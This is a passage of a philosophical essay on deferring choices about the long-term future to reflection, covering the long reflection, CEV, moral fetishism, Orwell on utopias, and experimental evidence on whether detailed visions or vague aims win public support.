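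The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021). He argued that people's many small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be extremely difficult. Anyone who wanted to prevent irreversible change for centuries would therefore have to control these small choices too. That would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thought it would deserve the name "world government".

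He also feared that it might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going by refusing to agree.

In terms of the grant, Hanson thinks that the delay subtracts much more than 2 points and that a failed reflection might be worse than nothing. Even if the delay subtracted only 3 points, waiting couldn't beat a 70% guess. If the delay still subtracted 2 points but failure meant a permanent trap that scored −5 instead of 0, waiting would be worth 13*q* − 5, and *q* would have to be above 12/13, or about 0.92, for waiting to beat the guess.

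In the comments on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which argues that humans are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, Ord replied that Hanson had criticized a proposal nobody had made. Ord wrote that he and MacAskill had wanted to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. They had not wanted to ban all new technology and choices until the reflection was over. He said narrower and safer tools could go ahead, and mentioned Wikipedia and theorem-proving software.

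This makes Hanson's and Ord's positions closer than they sound. Hanson allowed that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give people longer to consider especially important actions. Superintelligence and interstellar settlement might count as such areas. But Ord thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, which is hard to call a limited time, and he would still have to explain who would stop a determined government or company more than a thousand years from now.

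Others defended the idea in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum. One commenter suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and banning only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. That would need much less control. But as another participant replied, if a reversal counts however difficult it is, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. The rule would then permit nearly everything, including much of what the reflection was supposed to hold back.

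Another participant imagined a moratorium on the most powerful AI that would last for decades, until the major governments agreed to end it. Progress against poverty and disease would continue, but more slowly, so waiting would do fairly little harm, at least to people who were able to wait. A sceptic in the same discussion raised the case of ageing, supposing that researchers could stop it within a century. He doubted that people would fund medicine for the old and then forbid anyone to live past 120 for thousands of years, while philosophers considered whether an ageless society was a good idea. He thought people could delay expensive technologies that offer individuals little, but not ones that many people would badly want for themselves. The officials' first project, research into slowing ageing, is of the second kind.

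Hanson seems to have joined the discussion, and his comments suggest a deeper disagreement. He said he would prefer an unconstrained "age of em" to endless reflection. Ems are software copies of human brains, and Hanson has described at length a future economy run by them. Somebody asked whether he would agree that a century of reflection, followed by an age of em with sensible constraints, would be better still. He replied that he had little confidence that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve anything. He was doubting *q*, and making the reflection less burdensome or coercive wouldn't resolve that doubt.

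### Whether reflection would succeed

Ord is optimistic about *q* because, he argues, a messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society has brought dramatic moral improvement over three thousand years, often when very few people had the freedom to think about such things. He expects the process to succeed if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time. He wouldn't set up a formal structure for the reflection, because that could make a trap more likely.

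*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues the opposite from history. War and commerce punished societies and firms that misunderstood the world, and engineering taught people to follow a chain of reasoning. If a reflecting civilisation halted growth, its ideas would be corrected much less, and more of them would spread because they were enjoyable or flattering. People would also stop expecting their lives to improve, and would fight over what there was and devise moral arguments for why they deserved more of it. Japan shut itself off for centuries, and the essay's author knows of no great advance that resulted.

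The essay admits that the long reflection doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, and a single closed country is weak evidence about a whole planet. But its argument shows that *q* may depend on how people wait. Removing danger and competition makes the wait safer but may also make people worse at thinking. The essay takes one example of this conflict from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill wants fairly free migration, because when people move from one society to another, that is some evidence that the second is better to live in. He also suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest. A popular country that had reached its limit would have to turn migrants away, so migration would no longer provide evidence of how much people prefer it.

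Dai is more pessimistic than Ord about human abilities. The flaws he lists include being bad at philosophy, failing to notice this, and using morality to compete for status. He says that his proposed process of correction may fail. He still wants a long delay, which is consistent because he thinks people's present guesses about what is valuable are also very poor, so the alternative to waiting is worth little, as in the case with ten candidates.

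Nobody in this dispute has a good way to measure *q*. The officials would have to recognise success, but people who disagree about which arguments are good may also disagree about whether the reflection has worked. A confident majority in the year 5000 might have found the truth or stopped listening to the minority.

A government might also have to make some of the decisions it meant to postpone before it could start waiting. Stocker raised this problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and Hanson quoted him with approval. Getting rid of existential risks might take a global government or a single dominant power, and creating either would be among the most momentous and irreversible of political choices. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* concludes that it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages, because people have to trade one against the other throughout.

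Advocates of the long reflection also differ over the timing of superintelligence. Ord intended the reflection to come before anyone built it, and thought MacAskill had as well. MacAskill's viatopia essay is about the society that comes after superintelligence. It notes that the reflection might not take long, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. Waiting would then sacrifice almost nothing, but only for people who had already built the system Ord wants them to hold off building. So the two philosophers, who promoted the long reflection together, could give the legislator different advice about her bill.

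### Vetoes from distant selves

CEV derives caution from an unknown standard in its own way. Under the rule that Yudkowsky illustrated with cheesecake, a distant extrapolated wish counts more readily as a veto than as a command. The AI would need little agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of possible futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one. Commands would lose force faster than warnings as the extrapolation grew more distant, more muddled or less predictable.

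People could apply this rule without a superintelligence. Suppose officials are considering releasing an engineered gene that would spread through every wild population of some species and reduce its suffering. They might treat a 40% chance that people would one day be horrified by this as enough reason to refuse, but not treat a 40% chance that people would one day be delighted as enough reason to go ahead. They don't need to know which reaction is correct, and the rule makes sense if a release can't be undone but a refusal can.

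It works less well when doing nothing is also irreversible. If officials vetoed research into ageing, people would go on dying of it. Yudkowsky himself gave ageing as an example of an existing rule of life that was the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. The officials would have to decide whether to veto the research or its absence, and the asymmetry doesn't settle that.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky made this rule an optional extra because he was concerned about inertia. He would allow it in the initial dynamic only if it didn't get in the way of improvements. He observed that a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also takes compromise. If changing the starting program took near-unanimous agreement, humanity might be stuck with whatever the programmers wrote first.

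Hanson's worry that any small group could prolong the reflection has the same structure. A rule that makes vetoes easy protects whatever already exists, whether that is a wild species, a programmer's first draft or a regime of endless discussion. An advocate of vetoes therefore has to use her present judgement to choose what the vetoes will protect.

### Rules for the meantime

*So you've taken over the world* applies deferral to the near-term choices of someone whose AI project has gained control of the whole world. It is a thought experiment, and it insists that something must have gone horribly wrong for this to happen. It advises avoiding long-term commitments where possible and including a "release valve" in any that are necessary, so that people can undo them if a large majority later sees them as mistakes.

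But the instructions are quite specific. On the first day, the ruler should choose a council of people she admires, who will take charge in a month unless she changes the plan. In the first week, she should try to reduce violent conflict with as little intervention as possible, and press ahead with automated medical research, because people are dying unnecessarily every day. Within a month, she should guarantee important rights and draw up a better plan for interim government.

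Deferral explains the release valve and the staged handover of power, but not the instruction to pursue medical research. That instruction comes from the belief that it is bad for people to die of curable diseases, which the author already holds and doesn't propose to leave to later reflection. A ruler with no views about death could not derive the instruction from the principle of keeping options open, at least not without a long chain of further argument.

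Companies that build AI face a more realistic version of this problem, because their systems have to answer people today. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, appeals to ethics as refined by reflection and also sets firm rules for the present. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described the broader choice that developers face in writing such documents. The options range from an AI that simply obeys, like a hammer that can be used to drive in a nail or break a skull, to one that pursues its own goals. He wants something in between, with some concern for others and perhaps a broad, uncontroversial idea of a good outcome.

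Suppose a user asks such a model how to make smallpox. MacAskill notes that models already refuse requests like this. A firm rule lets the model refuse immediately, without estimating what humanity would think after long debate. Designers would write this rule even if they had never heard of extrapolated values. The appeal to reflection could also support it, since it is hard to imagine that people would plausibly conclude, after reflection, that helping someone make smallpox is a good idea.

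MacAskill's other example is a user who wants to cheat on his partner without being found out. This is legal, and people's moral views on how far an assistant should help differ much more. He says the models either refuse or push back. The designers can't claim that every plausible candidate agrees with them, so they have to rely on their own view of honesty, or of how much a machine should interfere in a user's private life.

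When a user brings the model a moral dilemma, MacAskill would like it to help the user reflect on their own values and reach a more enlightened view. He thinks it would be a mistake, at the moment, for the model to declare a particular moral theory true. This present-day policy does come from deferral, since a company that was sure of the right theory would have less reason to hold back. The policy covers how the model conducts the conversation, and the user still decides what to do about the dilemma.

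The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the case for leaving ideas of the good out of the model altogether. An AI with no preferences about the world might be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but wasn't sure whether it worked. He said an AI trained on the writing of people with goals might pick up some goal anyway, so it could be better to give it a mild one first. He suggested a world in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can reflect. He regards the safety of this approach as an empirical question. If experiments showed that plain obedience was safer, a company committed to deferring to humanity's later judgement would have a strong reason to remove the appeal to reflection from its model and keep the firm rules.

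## Whether people can be moved by a future left undescribed

The policies that advocates derive from deferral need support. Governments would have to sign a clause in a space treaty, and millions of people would have to go without things they want during a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI. According to the motivation charge, people won't do much of this for a future that nobody has described to them.

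In 2004 Yudkowsky put a price on speculation about the world CEV would create, but by 2008 he was arguing that people need some such speculation.

### Hope, wishes and a genie

Yudkowsky argued in blog posts that people may lose the will to create the future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. The posts were about what he called Fun Theory, his attempt to work out what would make life worth living in a much better world. One of his examples was cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died so that later medicine might revive them. Signing up for it takes hope. He thought working for a good future in general also takes hope, and that the future will be worse if people with nothing to look forward to don't join in.

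Yudkowsky was partly answering critics of longer life, such as Leon Kass and other members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Philosophers had found flaws in these critics' arguments, but he wanted a counterexample as well. He cited Susan Ertz's joke about people who long for immortality and can't fill a rainy Sunday afternoon. He thought the joke would sound plausible for as long as nobody could say what there would be to do that afternoon. One reader later commented that people often ask what anyone would do with immortality, and gave a favourite reply: "Anything. And everything. In that order." This reader clearly finds a blank future exciting, but also mentioned that a good deal of discussion usually follows, so the people who ask may need to hear more.

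In another post from 2008, which grew out of an exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to feel why a genie would be good to have if you haven't acknowledged any wishes that need granting. CEV is a kind of genie, so someone who has never thought about what is wrong with her life, or with the world, may agree that it would be useful without wanting it.

A commenter disagreed, and proposed first asking the genie for basic needs and a very high level of security, which would leave plenty of time for other wishes to come naturally. This is close to MacAskill's advice to secure the primary goods first. But a person who asks for food and safety has already named two wishes. The reply shows that people can want a genie without having a complete list of wishes, and Yudkowsky hadn't denied that.

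Yudkowsky's second worry was that an unspecified future may make people too optimistic. He argued that even the wishes people call simple contain a great deal of information. When people imagine a future without human beings, they may remove the taste for peanut butter but still picture minds that get bored, appreciate beauty and feel happy when they finish a task. They don't notice that these traits are human too, so they expect the future to be worth having whoever or whatever runs it. He believed that a future nobody steers carefully will probably contain almost nothing of value. This is easier to see once people have written down what they value and considered how much of it could be lost.

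Leaving the future undescribed can discourage effort, because pessimists see nothing worth working for and optimists assume that a good future will arrive by itself.

All this makes Yudkowsky's practical advice surprising. He advised people to keep their hopes for the future vague, to remember the horrors of the past in detail, and to give most of their attention to the present. He also warned against living so exclusively in a fantasy of the future that they can't get on with their lives now.

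The advice is consistent with the rest if a detailed picture is meant to convince people that a good future is possible. They don't need to keep the picture in mind afterwards. Yudkowsky wanted them to have a "legitimate reason to vaguely hope". A patient who has met someone who recovered from the same disease can be hopeful without knowing how her own recovery would go. If she has never heard of anyone recovering, she has much less reason for hope, however vividly she imagines recovering.

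He still supported deferral, writing in the post about the genie that the plan was to let a superintelligence decide what should be done with the world. An advocate can therefore describe a few good futures as examples without building any of them into the machine. But the audience may still hear an example as a promise, and an example that repels people could do more harm than giving no example.

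### Trillions of AI beings and no picture of them

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill made the complaint about AI companies. Many of them say they want to build AGI, meaning AI as good as humans, and he asked what a good society would look like with humans and trillions of AI beings in it. He said that the companies had no answer and that we were heading towards "this vision that is just a void". He also said that he was a moral philosopher and had no clue either.

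Wiblin, who was interviewing MacAskill, suggested that people don't spell out a vision because any concrete description immediately attracts objections. MacAskill agreed that this was part of the reason. The most common picture has humans in control and AI servants doing whatever people want, as software does now. If the servants turn out to have moral status, this begins to look like a dystopia. If they have rights instead, there will be so many of them that giving each even a tiny political weight would let them outweigh the human population. Wiblin guessed that society would end up somewhere in the middle, but neither could say what that would look like.

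This exchange weakens the complaint as a criticism of deferral. A company that published either picture would lose the support of people who found it monstrous, and might not win over many others. The lack of a description may be partly due to negligence, but sensible people also leave the future undescribed when every description they can think of is bad.

In his viatopia essay for Forethought, published the following January, MacAskill repeated that almost nobody had offered a positive vision of life after superintelligence. He wrote that people need a "north star" and have none. Viatopia is meant to serve as one once somebody has specified it well enough. But the lists in the essay don't mention how humans and AI systems should live together, the question he had put to the companies. His proposal for temporary laws on AI rights would postpone the answer.

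One reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that most visions of the future seem to come from the heads of the leading AI laboratories, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The reader worried that so few politicians, public intellectuals and ordinary people were offering any. This is a practical problem for advocates of deferral, because if they decline to describe a future, the public will still hear descriptions from people who are selling the technology.

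### Wanting the good and wanting particular things

Some philosophers would say there is something wrong with wanting an undescribed good, even if people can do it. Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire, which Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains with an example from W. V. Quine. A man who says he wants a sloop may want one particular boat, which is a *de re* desire, a desire about the thing itself. Or he may want to own any sloop, which is a *de dicto* desire, a desire for whatever fits the description.

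Moral desires divide in the same way. A woman may want her friends to be well and her neighbours to be free. She may also want to do whatever is right, even if she doesn't know what that is. Supporting CEV looks like a *de dicto* desire, because "whatever we would want if we knew more" is a description and nobody yet knows what fits it.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that being moved only by the wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a "fetish or moral vice". In a passage quoted in Carbonell's *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (2013), he wrote that good people care directly about honesty, fairness, and the happiness and suffering of their children and friends. Smith compared the fetishist to a husband in an example by Bernard Williams. The husband can rescue only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Williams said that if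 the husband also has to consider whether morality permits him to favour her, he has had "one thought too many". In an essay on moral saints, Susan Wolf similarly doubted that morality itself was a suitable object of passion in the way a concrete goal can be.

Smith was arguing against externalists, philosophers who think a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having any motive to do it. They need to explain why good people's motives reliably change when their moral opinions do. For example, a libertarian who loses an argument about fundamental values may start wanting to vote for the social democrats. The externalist can say that this voter wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith objected that the voter would then never have cared about liberty or equality for its own sake.

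An advocate of deferral can seem to have the same fault. If asked whether people in the year 3000 should have friends, she will say they should if humanity would want it on reflection. A critic might reply that someone who cared about friendship wouldn't need to wait to find out what humanity would want.

Carbonell answers Smith that a person can have both kinds of desire. The husband may love his wife enough to jump in at once and also check that he is doing nothing wrong, which would make him diligent. If he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, she ought to want him to check. Similarly, an advocate of deferral can care about friendship now and also want to know whether she is mistaken about it.

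Lillehammer argues that the wish to do right can motivate people when direct concern doesn't. He imagines a woman who is tired of her husband, meets someone charming at a party and is tempted to have an affair. She believes the affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at that moment she doesn't care about them. Her general wish to do the right thing stops her. Lillehammer doesn't consider this a fetish, and it is hard to disagree with him.

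*One Thought Too Few* (Aboodi 2017) argues that the wish serves another purpose when people are uncertain. In its example, a leader named Simona must make an important decision next week, and the right choice depends on whether equality is valuable in itself, as she has always believed. Her only good opportunity to think this over is tomorrow afternoon, and she has to set the time aside in advance. But she is more curious about whether states can own property on the moon, which has no bearing on the decision.

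Aboodi asks what could motivate her to spend the afternoon examining her belief about equality. Curiosity would lead her to study the moon instead. Her concern for equality can't motivate the inquiry either, because she may well conclude that equality matters less than she thought. Only a wish to make the right choice, whatever that is, gives her a good reason to examine the belief in time. Aboodi says that someone without this wish has "one thought too few."

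Aboodi counts among these motives the aim of acting on whatever conclusion ideal deliberation would reach, which is almost a definition of deferral. If he is right, a person who is seriously unsure what a good future contains needs the motive that Smith called a fetish, and would be worse off with only her direct attachments. His reply also applies to the caution involved in deferral. Brian Weatherson had applied Smith's charge to people like Martha, who thinks that eating steak is probably permissible but orders tofu because she might be wrong. Officials who refuse to release an engineered gene because people may one day be horrified are in the same position. Aboodi answers that Martha may just be trying to act on what fits best with everything she already believes about animals and people, and that nobody should call this a vice.

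Aboodi doesn't think people should always aim at what is right. In a companion paper, *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, he allows two exceptions. Sometimes it is better to act directly from an attachment, as when a man saves his drowning wife, and sometimes the wish to do right has practical disadvantages, such as using up precious time on reflection. A campaign with a vote next week might well be the second kind of case.

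There may also be a desire between the two that Smith contrasted, which *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* takes from the linguist Janet Fodor. A woman may want a green wool coat, any green wool coat. If her neighbour has one, it may then be true that she wants a coat like her neighbour's, though she has never seen it. Her desire has definite content but no particular object. Somebody could similarly want the people of the year 3000 to be safe and free, without having a particular arrangement in mind or thinking of safety and freedom as "whatever is good". Most people seem to care about the distant future in this way, if they care about it at all, and caring in this way is compatible with leaving a great deal to later reflection.

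These replies address whether the motive is admirable, but the motivation charge concerns whether it is strong and common enough to support a policy. Lillehammer's woman resists temptation for an evening, and Simona sets aside an afternoon. Neither has to give money for thirty years or vote against a cure for her own illness. Both are also invented characters, so their creators could choose to make them conscientious. Smith claimed only that motives follow moral judgement in good, strong-willed people.

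MacAskill gave a less comfortable example in the same 2025 interview, when Wiblin asked whether people would learn what is right through scientific and intellectual progress, and whether that would solve the problem. MacAskill answered that he worried less about people not knowing than about their not caring. People could easily find out how farmed animals suffer, but many deliberately choose not to. A long reflection might produce an excellent answer that the public had no wish to act on. Supporters of deferral need people to want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, both at the start of the process and at the end.

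### Orwell against the picture

Yudkowsky opened one of his Fun Theory posts with a passage from *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*, an essay George Orwell published under the name John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in December 1943. Orwell started from the same observation and gave nearly the opposite advice.

Orwell thought that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. H. G. Wells had imagined a world without war, poverty, disease or overwork. Orwell wrote that everybody wants to abolish these things, but nobody wants to wake up in a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms". Jonathan Swift attacked human society brilliantly, but when he tried to describe creatures he admired, he produced dreary, reasonable horses. Preachers could terrify a congregation with the details of hell but had little to say about heaven beyond "ecstasy" and "bliss".

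Orwell's explanation was that people can imagine happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they usually don't have enough to eat and Christmas comes once a year. Utopian writers try to make this kind of relief permanent, and Orwell compared them to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

If Orwell is right, advocates who describe the good future may end up worse off than if they had said nothing, because an unattractive description can drive people to support their opponents. He believed that the wish to avoid a world like Wells's had become a conscious political motive and was one of the sources of fascism.

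He also suggested that a movement should offer human brotherhood instead. Brotherhood was the real aim of socialism, he wrote, and happiness might never be more than a by-product. People died in civil wars and in the Gestapo's prisons for a world where human beings love one another instead of swindling and murdering one another, not for central heating and strip lighting. They wanted brotherhood "as a first step", and he thought that trying to foresee the later steps in detail only confused matters. He added that the world, then at war, wanted peace even though it had never had it and couldn't accurately define it.

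This is a good defence of leaving the distant future blank, but Orwell's socialist can point to the swindlers and murderers and say how people should treat one another once they have stopped. Advocates of deferral have less to offer. They can say that humanity should avoid extinction and argue about the rest afterwards. The first half is concrete, and Yudkowsky's advice to think specifically about past horrors would make it more so. The second half describes how people will make decisions but not how they will live. Still, some people care a great deal about having a say in decisions, and many have died for the right to vote.

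Orwell's evidence was also mostly literary. A novel without conflict is usually dull, but the life it describes might still be pleasant. Tastes also differ. Orwell took *Brave New World* to express people's fear of a rationalised, comfortable world, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post said its society seemed like quite an improvement. Another replied that the society deliberately damaged embryos to fit people to their jobs and had stopped improving.

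Belief in heaven is arguably evidence against both Orwell and the motivation charge. People have given up money, comfort and sometimes their lives in the hope of reaching a heaven that many Christian writers call indescribable, though Orwell said that the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, would attract nobody. Fear of hell may explain some of this, and so may trust, since a believer who can't picture heaven thinks she knows who is preparing it. Deferral requires similar trust in a process nobody has yet run or a machine nobody has yet built.

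### Agreement and enthusiasm

Recent supporters of viatopia claim that it has a political advantage over any utopia, since people who want different futures can all support it. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, maps the groups with a stake in the outcome and looks for practical ways to reach viatopia through them. Arel thinks a direct demand for comprehensive reflection might be politically unpalatable. Viatopia doesn't require everybody to care explicitly about the far future, and people could support its institutions for their own reasons.

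A commenter on the EA Forum described viatopia as a shared north star that motivates people without dictating the destination. The commenter lists principles for any organisation building superintelligence to sign, including no irreversible lock-in, a wide distribution of power and shared abundance. The commenter admits that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, but cites the United Nations Charter as a case where people did design them. However, the governments that signed the Charter in 1945 had just been through a world war and knew what they wanted to prevent. That is Orwell's kind of motive, and it isn't clear that the Charter's wording would have moved them without it.

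Other readers doubt that people would even agree on viatopia. In the replies to MacAskill's essay in Forethought's newsletter, one reader objected to his use of "we", arguing that most people can't or won't productively discuss where society should go. Even the more enlightened can't agree on anything significant, the reader added, so expecting a consensus is itself utopian. Another liked viatopia as a target but feared that there wouldn't be enough public will to slow down and think about it.

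Agreement on a vague aim can also conceal disagreements that matter. A critic in another forum discussion worried that people would use viatopia to keep the effective altruist and rationalist communities united while their moral views grew further apart. Something similar could happen on a larger scale if two parties both endorse "keeping options open", but one means that nobody should redesign human beings yet and the other means that people should be free to do so. They will discover the disagreement when the first bill on the subject is proposed.

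Some people do find openness exciting in itself. One of the newsletter's readers suggested that society should never settle on a final answer about how to live, and was much more attracted to a world that always stays open to improvement than to a viatopia that ends by choosing some grand vision. The person who wanted immortality to do "anything" and "everything" seems to feel the same way. But both had chosen to read essays on the long-term future, so they are poor guides to what a crowd would feel.

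In the discussion where the critic complained about glue, a defender of these ideas admitted that they had led to little action. People worried about AI catastrophe have founded organisations and companies, lobbied governments and produced much useful research, and the defender knew of no comparable plan for promoting viatopia. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the word "viatopia" is so new, but CEV has been around since 2004 and hasn't produced such a movement either. Catastrophe is easier to picture, which may be part of the reason.

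How much this matters depends on whether a policy needs people's consent or their effort. Suppose a detailed plan for the future wins over 100 people in a town of 1,000, who each work for it ten hours a month, and makes 400 others angry enough to oppose it. A promise to keep options open wins over 700 people, who each give it half an hour a month, and angers 20. The plan gets 1,000 hours of work a month and the promise gets 350. The promise is much better if the town only has to not object, but the plan may do better, despite its opponents, if people have to knock on doors for years.

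MacAskill's clause on travel beyond the solar system needs only consent, which it may get without enthusiastic supporters. An expiry date on a law about AI rights probably doesn't need them either. A long moratorium on superintelligence is much more demanding, because people would have to keep supporting it while their relatives died of diseases that the banned technology might have cured. They would be able to picture in great detail what they were giving up.

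## Evidence on detailed visions, vague aims and public support

The town of 1,000 people was hypothetical, and nobody seems to have run the comparison in a real town. Psychologists have studied how imagining an ideal society affects people's willingness to act, and political scientists have studied whether voters mind vague candidates. None of their experiments tests deferral to extrapolated values, but they test some of the assumptions behind the motivation charge.

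### Writing down a utopia

For *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) recruited 201 Americans online and divided them into four groups. Three groups spent a few minutes describing their own idea of the best possible society, and the fourth went straight to the questions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to take actions such as volunteering for an organisation that supports social change, giving it money, or talking to friends and family about the need for change. The people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 and the others 4.34, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Those who had described a utopia were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair, by about half a standard deviation.

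A further experiment, with 197 people, suggests that the order in which people consider the ideal and the present matters. Participants who described an ideal society, either alone or before describing the present one, were more willing to act than those who described only the present society or an ordinary day. But those who described the present first and the ideal second were no more willing than these comparison groups. The researchers propose that people use an ideal as a standard for judging the present only if the ideal comes first. If so, a speech that describes today's troubles before a better future uses the less effective order. But each group had only about forty people, so the evidence is too limited to justify rewriting campaign speeches yet.

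The experiments measured intentions, and it is easy to say that one would like to volunteer. They were also small, with only a 56% chance, by the researchers' own calculation, of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The pooled estimate for willingness to act is much larger, at 0.66, but it includes surveys in which people who already liked thinking about ideal societies also said they wanted to change their own. Such people may just be more political. The surveys also found them keener on escapist daydreaming, though the experiments didn't find that describing a utopia made people more escapist.

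The critic can use these results to argue that imagining a good society makes people somewhat more willing to act. But the participants imagined their own societies, presumably very different ones, so the experiments don't show that a movement's leaders need to supply a blueprint. An advocate of deferral could ask her audience what they hope for without endorsing any of the answers. She might still have trouble later, because the questions were about changing society in general, and people with different utopias may want different changes.

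### Green cities, clever robots and kind people

In a later study, *Greens or space invaders*, the same research group gave some participants a specific vision of a city to imagine. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked one group to imagine an ecologically friendly city with clean energy, plenty of room for plants and animals, and just enough for everyone to share and nobody to be poor. Another group imagined a city where computers and robots met almost every human need and desire and everyone had access to material wealth. A third group described an ordinary day.

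In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither city made much difference to people's motivation to change the world. Motivation averaged 5.13 out of 7 for the green city, 5.08 for the technological one and 4.73 for the ordinary day, and gaps that small could easily be due to chance. But people in the green group who liked their city more were also more eager for change, while there was no clear link in the technological group.

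The researchers then gave each participant a one-dollar bonus and the chance to donate some of it to charity. People who liked the green city were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. This measures behaviour, though with only a dollar at stake. The correlation is weak evidence that the picture caused the donations, because the researchers could randomly assign which city people imagined but not how much they liked it. Someone who already cares about the environment will probably like both the green city and the Sierra Club.

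The second experiment, with 288 people, found a clearer effect. Participants rated how likely they were to do ten things for the environment in the next year, such as sign a petition. The green group averaged 4.05 out of 7, about 0.4 standard deviations above the ordinary-day group's 3.35. The technological group averaged 3.27. Questions about the environment favour the vision of a green city. The three groups hardly differed on striving to improve the economy, where the technological vision of robots and abundance might have had the advantage.

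The technological city resembles both what many people imagine when AI companies promise abundance and the picture of obliging AI servants that MacAskill found so common. In the first experiment, participants thought life there would be less warm than their own lives. Hornsey and others, whose work Fernando and colleagues cite, asked people in several countries for their ideal amount of health, freedom, happiness and other goods. The answers clustered at 70–80% of the maximum, so a promise to fulfil every desire may offer more than most people want. If AI companies described the future they are building, as some critics demand, the description might not inspire anyone.

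The researchers think much of the green city's advantage came from people's belief that they could help to build it. Participants in the second experiment rated ordinary people's ability to help bring about the green city at 5.12 out of 7, compared with 4.43 for the technological one. Most people can join a campaign or change what they buy, but few can invent a robot, and many expect technology to advance regardless of what they do.

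If that explanation is right, it is a particular problem for CEV, which gives most people nothing to do but wait. A long reflection would give them more to do, but in Ord's plan it begins only once humanity is safe. Advocates who want volunteers may therefore do better to explain what people can usefully do this year than to describe the distant future.

Support for a change may also depend on how people expect others to behave after it. In *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people in eight studies imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as governments dealing with climate change, relaxing abortion laws or legalising marijuana, or a religious group becoming more powerful. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, inequality and technology, and in how warm, competent and moral its people would be. The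 researchers then looked at which of these expectations went with support for the change. According to Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), the strongest common element was benevolence, as people supported policies they thought would make the population friendlier and more moral.

This fits Orwell's advice to promise brotherhood. It also suggests that an advocate might motivate people by saying how they will treat one another, while leaving open what they will own or what bodies they will have. She can draw on CEV for this, since it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were, and most people presumably wish they were kinder. But support for a change could instead lead people to expect kindness from it, since somebody who already wants to legalise marijuana may find it easy to imagine that everyone will be nicer afterwards.

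### Voters and the vague candidate

Elections offer a more direct test of vagueness because a vague candidate has to compete with a precise one. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, surveyed 1,001 American adults in August 2007. They asked for each person's view on government services, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease, and then described two candidates. The precise candidate took one position, such as a medium increase. The vague one might promise to increase services without saying by how much, which covered three of the seven positions.

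Across all the match-ups, people chose the vague candidate about half the time. To isolate the effect of vagueness, Tomz and Van Houweling also showed the same people two precise candidates, one of whom stood exactly in the middle of the vague candidate's range. Without party labels, 207 people chose the middle candidate's rival when both were precise, and 39 of them switched to the middle candidate's vague counterpart. Another 275 chose the middle candidate when he was precise, and 35 of them left him when he was vague. So vagueness gained a net 4 votes out of 482, or 0.8 percentage points. With party labels, the gain was 9 out of 429, or 2.1 points. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance, but neither is evidence that voters punish vagueness.

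Results varied widely around the averages. When candidates without party labels stood on opposite sides of a voter and equally far from her, 64% of people preferred the vague one. When the precise candidate stood in the exact middle of the vague one's range, only 32% did. Vagueness may therefore help a candidate whose opponent has different aims, but hurt one whose opponent has roughly the same aims and states them precisely.

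Party loyalty also helped vague candidates. Democrats and Republicans assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was about a third of a step on the scale closer to their own views than the middle of his range was. They didn't assume that vague candidates from the other party were farther away by a comparable amount. An advocate of deferral may benefit in the same way among people who already trust her, because they will assume that humanity's considered wishes are much like their own. She may lose their support if those wishes turn out to be different.

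This evidence concerns mild vagueness, though. A candidate who promises to increase services has still given a direction. Promising "whatever we would want if we knew more" is closer to covering all seven positions, which no candidate in the experiment did. Real politicians rarely do so either. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about tax policy from the presidential and vice-presidential debates of 2007 and 2008. About 48% took a single position, 41% covered three, and fewer than 1% covered all seven.

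A newer experiment comes closer to testing complete silence. In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) surveyed 1,593 German voters using an eleven-point left–right scale. When one party had an exact position and the other a three-point range, 49.5% chose the party with the range, much as in the American study. Separate groups of about 400 voters read descriptions in words instead. A party whose proposals put it "somewhere at 3, 4, or 5", or at the matching points on the right, got 40.2% against a precise rival. A party whose leaders had avoided taking positions on the main issues, and hadn't said what they would do in office, got 25.1%. A party still split between rival camps did little better, with less than 30%.

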